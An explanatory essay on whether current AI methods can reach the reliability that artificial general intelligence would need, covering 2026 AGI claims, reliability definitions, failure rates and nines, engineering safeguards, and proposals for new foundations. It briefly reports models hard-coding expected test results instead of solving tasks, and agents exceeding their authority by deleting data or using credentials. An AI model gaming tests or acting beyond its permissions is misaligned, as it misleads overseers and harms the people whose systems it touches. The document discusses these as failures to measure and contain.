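# Are the technical foundations of current AI reliable enough for artificial general intelligence?

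## What reliability means and how much of it an AGI would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. In September 2026, senior executives at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at the chip company Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. They were referring to large neural networks that learn from text and feedback, and that run inside ordinary software that lets them take actions as well as write answers. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can ever be reliable enough for the work an AGI would do.

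Part of the disagreement comes from how unevenly the systems perform. Days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to put it into checkable form and verify it. Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation. Both scores are OpenAI's own and appear in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report by AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers. Earlier in the year, the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, had described the same unevenness. According to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models excel at complex work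 but fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

A person who can do something very hard can probably do something easier, so an employer can expect a prize-winning mathematician to manage an expenses form. That inference is unsafe with current AI systems, and users have noticed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

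### How present systems work

A neural network is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first stage of training, the network reads an enormous body of text and predicts the next word at each point. A program compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a model that writes fluently and knows a great deal. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the task is special because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world, not just grammar.

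The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a person, another model, or a program that runs the model's code scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. According to Heise online's summary of the safety report, much of the recent progress came from this later stage. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest so far, used more than 100,000 processors, and was the first in which other models had a significant role in supervising the training.

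The finished model only produces text. To make it an agent, developers put it in a loop. The model writes out an action, such as a search or a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory, checks and limits, and it can matter as much as the model. When the ARC Prize organisation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests. But more scaffold is not always better. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that some of the instructions his staff had painstakingly written for earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

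So the reliability of the whole system is what matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant. The retrieval software finds an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though each part seems to have done its job.

"Technical foundations" covers both the methods people use to build an AI system and the knowledge of why and when those methods work. Bridge engineers have both, while AI developers have very powerful methods but much less of the knowledge. Pan and colleagues contrast today's models with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose rules of inference anyone could read. Rabanser and colleagues say that nobody yet understands the link between how a model is trained and how it behaves in use. Model outputs also carry no guarantee of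 correctness, which Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, proposes to address by redesigning the software around the model. The underlying question about AGI and reliability is whether the methods can keep succeeding without this knowledge.

### Reliability, capability and accuracy

Engineers define reliability as the ability of a system to perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) takes this definition from the international standards. If T is the time of the first failure, then reliability at time t is R(t) = P(T > t), the probability that the system, under those conditions, has not yet failed by t. Calling a system "99% reliable" is therefore incomplete without stating the period and the tasks.

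Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why these blanks are hard to fill for an AI agent. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate. The software, data and users around it also keep changing, so its operating conditions are not fixed. Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence, and they hold that the evidence stops being valid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. Rabanser and colleagues would rather measure what they can now and formalise later, much as software engineers counted defects before they had theories of them.

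The strict definition of reliability is hard to apply to an AGI, because a system meant for nearly any task has no obvious operating envelope. One can still specify an envelope for each job, but then calling an AGI reliable means making many separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Capability is what a system can do at all, and accuracy is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. Neither is enough to tell how far anyone can depend on it. For example, two agents could both be 60% accurate, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks, and the second on about 8% (0.6⁵). A manager can give the first agent the tasks it handles and keep the rest, but can't divide the work this way with the second,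 because it could fail on any task. The distinction disappears at 100% accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues concede, but current models are far from that on realistic agent tasks.

The same researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means that the same request under the same conditions gets the same result. An airline agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on three out of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. Robustness means that the system keeps working when conditions change, such as when a customer writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", a database starts returning dates in another format, or a search tool times out. In the broader sense, robustness also covers hostile inputs, which Rabanser and colleagues don't measure.

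Predictability is whether anyone can see a failure coming. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A coding agent that claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time is badly calibrated. Suppose its makers correct the numbers, and it now reports 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, because its confidence no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The last of the four concerns is severity. Two file-management agents can have the same success rate even if one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by deleting them.

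Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never wanted. They also leave uptime and ease of repair out of reliability, treating them as infrastructure matters. Both belong to sustainability, which is whether people can keep a system performing for years with an acceptable amount of money, energy, hardware and upkeep. Lin and Zhang call reliability a moving target because a system that was reliable in testing may not stay reliable over long use.

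### What the definitions of AGI imply

Brockman said at Astra's launch that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Axios reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more processors. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution the same day.

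The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the market research firm Forrester says Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also accuses Marcus of moving the bar towards superintelligence. The AGI Society found that neither executive's statements included a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists.

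Definitions of AGI differ considerably in how much reliability they require. Agüera y Arcas counts a system as general once it can do an open-ended range of things that nobody trained it to do. By that standard, an AGI can be unreliable. AGI arrived with the first large language models, which Musser describes as barely articulate.

A test based on a single achievement requires little more reliability. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Huang that AGI is an AI that can start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Huang thought AI could already do this, and noted that the company need not last: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). This leaves out the "specified period" in the engineers' definition. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage propose a broader test, in which a system must complete at least eight of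 ten very different tasks. However, a system that completes a task once may fail at it the next time.

Other definitions bring in reliability by comparing AI with people. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework separates how broad a system's abilities are from how well it performs, and grades performance against skilled adults. A system could reach a given level on average scores while making rare mistakes that no skilled adult would make, so its rating depends heavily on whether the tests count those mistakes. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is the most demanding definition, because nobody would be there to catch an autonomous system's errors. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, treats flexibility in the real world, which engineers would call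 robustness, as the core of general intelligence and says that benchmark scores do not establish it.

Even if Brockman is right that AGI exists under a definition based on breadth, a business could still be right to refuse the same system unsupervised access to its accounts.

### How many nines

Engineers often count success rates in nines. Two nines is 99%, three nines is 99.9%, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. There is no single number of nines that an AGI needs, because the harm from a given failure rate depends on how much work the system does, whether anyone checks that work, how bad its mistakes are and whether anyone can undo them.

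The more tasks a system performs, the more reliable it needs to be. A worker who gets 999 tasks in 1,000 right would be highly valued in most offices, but a system with the same success rate that performs a million unattended tasks a day fails 1,000 times a day. At 99.99% reliability it would fail 100 times a day, and at 99.9999% it would fail once.

The other factors fit into a simple formula. Let N be the number of tasks a day, q the chance of failure on each, r the share of failures that a reviewer catches in time, and c the average cost of a failure that gets through. The expected daily loss is N × q × (1 − r) × c. Now compare two systems that each do a million tasks a day at 99.9%, with costs invented for illustration:

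- A coding assistant's suggestions go to programmers, who catch 90% of the bad ones. A bug that slips through costs 50 dollars to fix later. The loss is 100 × 50, or 5,000 dollars a day, plus the programmers' time.
- An agent sends payments with no review, and a wrong payment loses 500 dollars for good. The loss is 1,000 × 500, or 500,000 dollars a day.

The payment agent would have to fail only ten times a day to bring its losses down to the assistant's level. That requires 99.999% reliability, two more nines from what could be the same model. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review has let coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, but that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, said much the same at Astra's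 launch: when models do more autonomously, "we have to be able to trust them more."

The formula makes the machine look more reliable than it is because it averages errors and doesn't account for whether they happen together. A single fault that makes every copy of a model misread the same invoice on the same morning is harder to manage than 1,000 separate small errors.

Ordinary software can reduce some of these numbers. Marron gives the example of an agent that reads the message "lunch was $45.50", computes half and pays a friend. The language model only works out the amount and has no access to the payment credentials. A separate conventional program makes the transfer, and only if the amount is above zero and either under a spending limit or explicitly approved. This firmly caps the damage from a single payment but doesn't ensure that the amount is correct. If the model fails to halve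 the bill, $45.50 is still above zero and probably under the limit.

### What other fields demand, and what people manage

Industries whose failures can kill people set their reliability targets by severity. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable it must be. The target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours, the figure that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training provider, explains that under the European wording, such a failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

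The FAA, however, exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its probability rules because evacuations can unfold in too many ways for anyone to determine the odds. It accepts required design features or specific demonstrations instead. The situations an AI agent could encounter while acting freely on the internet also seem too varied for anyone to determine its odds of failure.

Outside aviation, the main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the IEC's own preview describes them as target failure measures for a safety function, meaning one protective job such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives these bands:

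| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand | Worst case allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

Four nines is enough for the strictest level, SIL 4, because the demands are rare. A SIL 4 function that acts once a year would, at the worst rate allowed, fail dangerously about once in 10,000 years. An agent that did a million tasks a day and failed at the same rate per task would fail 100 times a day. Most of those failures would be harmless, so anyone setting a target for AI has to specify which failures count.

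People are far less reliable than the aviation figure. The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced HEART, a method for estimating human error, in the 1980s. It assigns an error probability of about 0.16 to a complex task that requires real comprehension and skill, and 0.02 to a routine, well-practised task done quickly. Even for a thoroughly familiar task done by a motivated expert with time to correct slips, the probability is 0.0004, or a little better than three nines. These are planning values for industrial safety studies, so they apply only roughly to office work.

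Aviation reaches its reliability targets with fallible pilots and mechanics by using backups, cross-checks and a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. No human professional meets a standard of one failure in a billion, so it would be unfair to hold a bare model to it. But it would also be misleading to call a model "as reliable as a person" and then have it replace someone whose work was supervised and countersigned, and who had a far smaller workload.

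A fair comparison measures an AI system and its safeguards against a human organisation and its safeguards, on the same work and in the same units. This is possible for driving because crashes per mile can be measured for both, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash rates against human benchmarks. For most cognitive work, nobody has comparable figures. Reports of AI failures rarely record how many tasks the system performed, as Pan and colleagues point out, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

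## Two arguments that present methods are enough

People who think present methods can make AI reliable enough for AGI give two reasons. Some, mostly at AI laboratories, expect further training to make models as dependable as skilled people. Others, mostly engineers, expect models to keep making mistakes, and want to build systems around them that catch mistakes or limit the damage.

### Training a more reliable model

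The argument from training has four premises. Models fail less often as developers make them larger and train them longer. The qualities that developers deliberately train for have improved. Developers can train for reliability too. And a system only has to be as reliable as a person, which is far from perfect. If all four are true, developers can reach AGI with more of the training that has worked so far, without a new kind of AI.

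Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has held a version of this view since 2017, when he wrote a memo titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He said that reinforcement learning now improves models as regularly as text prediction did. Each doubling of training adds roughly the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks.

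Amodei's clearest example of falling failure rates was OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer. Claude's failure rate on it fell from about 85% to between 30% and 35% in fifteen months. He added that computer use still "has to pass a point of reliability", and that this was holding up deployment. He did not think AGI had arrived, but he thought existing training, combined with what models can pick up from very long prompts, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He gave 90% odds of getting there within ten years.

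Current and former OpenAI researchers have said similar things. The investment firm Sequoia Capital published an interview with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on the later stages of training, discusses how his team reduced the error rate at each step before releasing GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra. He thinks AI progress suddenly feels real partly because the tools have become reliable enough to be useful in practice.

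The best independent support for the second premise comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who are sceptical of the conclusion. They found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency and discrimination had improved little. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but couldn't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, is consistent with their suspicion, since it lists factuality and "calibrated thinking" among the things the team works to improve. An optimist can conclude that consistency has lagged because nobody has tried very hard to train it. Rabanser and colleagues allow for this, but say that consistency may instead be harder to train.

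The third premise depends on feedback. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that the method could now provide "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". He means a dependable check on whether the model succeeded, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. Human ratings are a poorer check because people have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Even tests are imperfect, since models sometimes write the expected results into a program instead of solving the problem. Douglas thought in May 2025 that the method's abilities had been conclusively demonstrated only in mathematics and competitive programming.

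Patel asked Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken about a finding from Tsinghua University that seemed to undercut their view. Given enough tries, a model without reinforcement learning could answer questions as well as a model with it, which suggests that the training adds no new abilities and only makes right answers more likely. Douglas replied that the experiment had probably used too little training to settle the matter, and that reinforcement learning had taught earlier systems to play Go and chess better than any human. Bricken connected the finding to reliability. If training raises a model's share of right answers from 5% to 95%, its users benefit even if a critic can say that the model has learned nothing new.

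Training for reliability could push this further. A developer could set the same task many times, with reworded instructions and broken tools, and reward the model only if it succeeds every time. This would take more computation as the model improved, because a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one failure for training to correct.

Patel worried mainly that developers might spend a decade building a separate feedback loop for every skill. When Patel raised a similar objection in 2026, Amodei answered that developers don't have to cover every skill, because training on enough different tasks carries over to others. He had seen this happen with text. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other writing, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei expects the same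 as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics to code and then to everything else, and says that skills are already carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* describes OpenAI's efforts to extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks that are harder to check. Amodei's remaining doubt is about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, where nobody can quickly check the result. If skills don't carry over that far, training could produce a model that programs very well but plans unreliably.

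Supporters of the argument disagree about how much of the problem is reliability. Douglas said in 2024 that agents lacked the extra nines of reliability. A year later he told Patel that this was probably wrong, and that agents struggled more with missing context and with loosely defined tasks that involve a lot of exploration. Bricken still thought the problem was reliability.

The last premise uses human performance as the standard. In May 2025 Amodei said that models might already hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, less often than people do on well-defined factual questions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). The human standard is low for some work. By the HEART estimates, a model that succeeded 98% of the time would match a person doing a routine task quickly. But Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that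 models are "inherently statistical systems", that developers grow them more than they build them, and that making them reliable is very difficult.

A model that is accurate enough would not need separate training for consistency. At 60% accuracy, it matters a great deal whether an agent's failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in some of them. At 99.9%, an agent that attempts each task five times would succeed every time on 99.5% to 99.9% of tasks, however its failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues reply in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* that reliability would stop being a problem for autonomous, high-stakes work only at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there.

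### Building a reliable system from unreliable parts

The second argument is that engineers can treat a language model as one more unreliable part, because they have long built dependable systems from parts that fail. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) points to redundancy, which can mean a spare machine, a second program, extra data that exposes corruption, or time to repeat an operation.

Pan and colleagues set out the methods in most detail. They think that established reliability engineering is a usable foundation for AI and that engineers need no new statistics to begin. Pan and colleagues also want new measurements and safeguards, because AI systems change so fast. An invented example of an agent that handles airline refund requests shows how their programme would work.

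The airline's engineers begin by defining failure in terms of how the agent works as well as the result. An agent fails if it pays the correct refund without checking who is asking, or if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. If it recognises that a claim is unclear and passes it to a person, Pan and colleagues count that as a success. This makes high reliability much easier to reach, because the agent doesn't have to solve every case as long as it can recognise the ones it would get wrong.

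The engineers then limit the operating conditions. They might allow only refunds under 300 dollars, on tickets the airline sold directly, in two languages and with one version of the booking software. People handle everything else. These limits let the engineers test the agent on a representative sample of the cases it will handle.

Next comes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list every way they can think of for the system to fail, along with the causes, the effects, the warning signs and the controls. Pan and colleagues extend the list beyond the model. They look for failures in single components, in the agent's cycle of planning and acting, in its conduct (such as exceeding its authority), and in the way that several agents and their human overseers work together. These are some of the entries in their analysis, put into plainer words:

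| What goes wrong | Typical cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Weak estimates of uncertainty | Confident errors | Correct the confidence scores; pass doubtful cases to a person |
| Tool failure | Timeouts or a changed interface | A spike in tool errors | Monitor the tools; cut off a failing one |
| Bad memory | Nothing removes old or conflicting entries | The agent repeats unsupported statements | Filter what goes in; let entries expire |
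| Unsafe action | Vague instructions and excessive permissions | An attempt to delete data or use credentials | Minimal permissions; a separate approval step; a way to undo |
| Lost information between agents | Repeated summarising | Important facts missing after a handover | Pass on the source text; use fewer handovers |

Engineers can also use the analysis to decide what to test. A rare failure might take months to appear under ordinary requests, so Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers run far more tasks than normal, give the system misleading documents or make tools fail on purpose. The engineers then check whether the system detects the fault, contains it and recovers.

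Containment relies on ordinary software that the model can't change. Every payment, message or change to a record goes through a separate program that blocks anything the agent has no authority to do. A second program monitors for sequences of actions that are individually harmless but together don't fit the task. Depending on the risk, the system may log an action, pause, ask a person, block the action or cut the agent off. Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's, but restrict its access as if it couldn't be trusted.

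Programmers can build some of this into the programming language. In Marron's bill-splitting example, the program accepts only a dollar amount from the model. If the model doesn't supply one, the program stops and pays nothing. Xing and Lin suggest similar checkpoints inside larger systems, so that a planning agent would reject a model's output when the model's uncertainty is too high. They also suggest that systems switch to simpler, more cautious behaviour or return to an earlier safe state when something goes wrong. The extra checks use computing power and energy, so they propose using more of them when the stakes are higher.

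Companies that run agents report much the same approach. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026), the industry analyst Ben Lorica describes how agents at Duke Energy, an American utility, coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people.

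Nick Ung of Lyft warned, however, that agents with tightly scripted workflows can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee. Lyft therefore limits what its agents are allowed to do but doesn't prescribe every step of their reasoning.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Lorica cautions that most of the results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Duke Energy and DBS also leave the final judgement to people, so their experience supports using agents under supervision but provides little evidence about agents working alone.

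### How fast repairs make a system more reliable

Once the refund agent is in service, its engineers record each failure, along with the software version and how much work the agent has done. They might measure that work in hours or tool calls, or in miles for a car. They find the cause of the failure, apply a fix such as retraining, a change in policy or a tighter limit, and check whether failures have become rarer. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth.

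Driverless cars already have such records. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. If those trends had continued, Cruise would have needed 32 months for a tenfold improvement and Pony AI 16. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four companies, about one disengagement per 12,000 miles, but its improvement of 2% a month was too small to distinguish from chance. Zoox showed no improvement, but its mileage was limited. A disengagement isn't a crash, and the count misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted, so the figures are better evidence that engineers can measure an AI system's improvement than of how safe the cars were.

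Engineers often model reliability growth with a power law, N(t) = a × t^b, where N(t) is the total number of failures after t tasks, and a and b are constants estimated from failure records. The failure rate is constant when b is 1 and falls with use when b is below 1.

Suppose the refund agent's total failures grow as the square root of use, with a = 1 and b = ½. Its failure rate at any moment is the slope of that curve, 1/(2√t), so t has to become a hundred times larger to make the rate ten times smaller.

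| Tasks so far | Failures so far | Current failure rate | Current success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 99.995% |

An airline with 1,000 refund requests a day would take almost three years to reach the second row and more than 270 years to reach the third. A service that handles a million tasks a day would get from the second row to the third in 99 days, so AI companies benefit from how widely their products are used. But the agent also has to fail 900 more times to reach the second row and another 9,000 times to reach the third. This kind of growth is acceptable only where containment already works. An airline can survive 9,000 bad refunds if a spending limit keeps each one small, but no aircraft maker could accept 9,000 crashes as a way to learn.

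A tenfold improvement takes about 27 times as much use if the exponent b is 0.3, and more than 2,000 times as much if b is 0.7. The model also assumes that engineers can find the cause of each failure and fix it without breaking something else. Retraining a neural network can undo earlier abilities, so Pan and colleagues propose giving every update a version number, testing it independently and comparing failure rates before and after.

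Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He calls improving reliability a "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of effort. This can be consistent with the square-root model if use grows exponentially. The hundredfold increase in use that the model requires for each nine is about 6.6 doublings, so if use doubled every six months, each nine would take a little over three years.

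### Borrowing from human organisations

Hospitals and banks get dependable work from fallible people by dividing tasks, supervising staff and having them check one another's work. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers adapt what researchers know about such organisations to groups of AI agents.

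One of their examples is an agent that uses software tools. A single agent with access to every tool has to understand them all, so it needs a very capable model. With so many tools, it is also more likely to make one up. Instead, each software provider could supply an agent that knows its own tools, or the designer could split the job among a coordinator, a planner, a retriever and a verifier. Either way, each agent needs less ability and authority.

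Designers of medical systems face a similar choice. They can have agents imitate a panel of specialists, which makes it easier to bring in the right expertise for each patient, or assign each agent a step in a fixed procedure, which makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce.

Adding agents also has drawbacks, because large organisations spend more of their effort on coordination. Xian and colleagues therefore count an organising principle as useful only if it makes the system perform better than some baseline, on average over a set of tasks. They also insist that the principles be "machine-compatible", since AI agents don't behave like employees. For instance, an agent may not keep to its assigned role over a long conversation. They call their accounts preliminary and offer them as a guide to design, but they don't show by experiment that the accounts make agents more reliable.

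### Where the arguments differ

The argument from training requires the model itself to become dependable, while the argument from engineering accepts a model that sometimes fails, as long as the rest of the system catches enough of the failures. For example, if a model fails on 1% of tasks and the rest of the system catches 99 of every 100 failures, only one task in 10,000 goes wrong. A company can act on both arguments at once, since a better model leaves fewer failures to catch.

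Different evidence would count against each argument. If more training stopped making models more consistent, that would weaken the argument from training, but engineers could still build safeguards. The argument from engineering fails for jobs where nobody can say in advance what a failure looks like, or where checking the work takes as much skill as doing it, though a well-trained model might still do those jobs well.

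The arguments also lead to different predictions about the scaffold. If training succeeds, much of the scaffold should become unnecessary, and Greg Brockman's remark that old instructions now make Astra perform worse suggests that some of it already is. But those instructions were about how to do the work. Engineers would still limit an agent's authority even with a much better model, just as banks require two signatures even from employees they trust.

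For AGI, the harder problem for engineers is generality, because their methods all start from a specific job with known limits. They could reply that one general model could work across the thousands of different jobs that large organisations already run, each with its own rules and checks.

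## Two arguments that new foundations are needed

Many researchers doubt that more training and better safeguards will be enough for AGI. Some think neural networks pick up the wrong things from training, so a reliable system would have to learn in another way or represent the world differently. Others worry more that nobody can predict when a network will fail, which would remain a problem even if networks learned very well. Critics often make both complaints, but the two problems have different remedies.

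### Regularities that hold only in training

Training reinforces whatever helps a model give right answers, so if most photographs of cows show grass, an image classifier can learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. Suppose 95% of the cows in a collection stand on grass. A classifier that used only the background would find 95% of them and do just as well on test photographs from the same collection, but it would miss almost every cow on a beach.

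Researchers call this shortcut learning. The move from grass to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. Nguyen also gives examples from language models. Models that could solve research-level mathematics problems have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and simple reversals of word order have caused errors in others.

More varied training data is the obvious remedy, and it often helps, because grass is a poor clue to whether an image contains a cow when many of the training images show cows on beaches. Dario Amodei relies on the same idea when he expects training on enough different tasks to carry over to the rest. Critics answer that nobody can collect examples of every situation in advance, and that a system with a proper representation of a cow wouldn't need them, though they disagree about how to build such a system.

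### Four proposals for a different kind of system

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program handles exactly. In a New York Times essay summarised in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), he asked for proper world models, some built-in core knowledge so that a system doesn't learn everything from scratch, and different tools for different problems. He uses "world model" to mean a stable record of things and their properties that the system keeps up to date. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) quotes him as saying that "without world models, you cannot achieve reliability."

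For example, an AI agent might keep track of stock. A database that lists 40 boxes will always show 30 after someone removes ten. A language model without a database has only the text of earlier messages, so it must work out the current number again each time someone asks.

One of Marcus's favourite pieces of evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A few lines of ordinary code can solve it for any n. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models solved it with a few disks but failed with more. Marcus concluded from this result that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, and he returns to it in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

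But an agent that can run code can solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with a short program instead of writing out all 1,023 moves. Marcus could fairly call that a neurosymbolic system, since a network wrote the program and an exact procedure carried it out. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church", and Nguyen also counts tool use as a neurosymbolic element. On this broad reading, developers have already adopted part of Marcus's proposal. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a good example, because a network found the proof and a conventional program checked it. On a narrower reading, which requires symbols to be part of how the system represents the world, developers have not yet done so. Marcus was still writing in 2026 that the field badly needs neurosymbolic AI and world models, and that software verification matters more than ever.

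Yann LeCun also wants world models but means something else by the term. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and he wants to keep them. He objects to building intelligence on text. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He left Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion.

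LeCun uses "world model" to mean a network that predicts what will happen after an action. His design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), has an encoder E that turns an observation x, such as a few frames of video, into a compact description E(x). A predictor P uses that description and a proposed action a to estimate the description of the next observation, x′. Training reduces the distance between the prediction P(E(x), a) and the actual description E(x′). To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and chooses one whose predicted result meets the goal without breaking a set limit.

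The system predicts descriptions because most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun's view that video generators hide this difficulty by inventing plausible details. He also said that AMI's models can already flag physically impossible events. That is evidence that the models have learned some regularities of the physical world, but an agent that does a job dependably would need much more.

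In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks language models work well because most of the reasoning is symbol manipulation. That exception covers the mathematical results of 2026, but not Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to find out what its actions do. LeCun's claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions now looks too strong. He could still reply that simple game worlds are much more predictable than a real kitchen.

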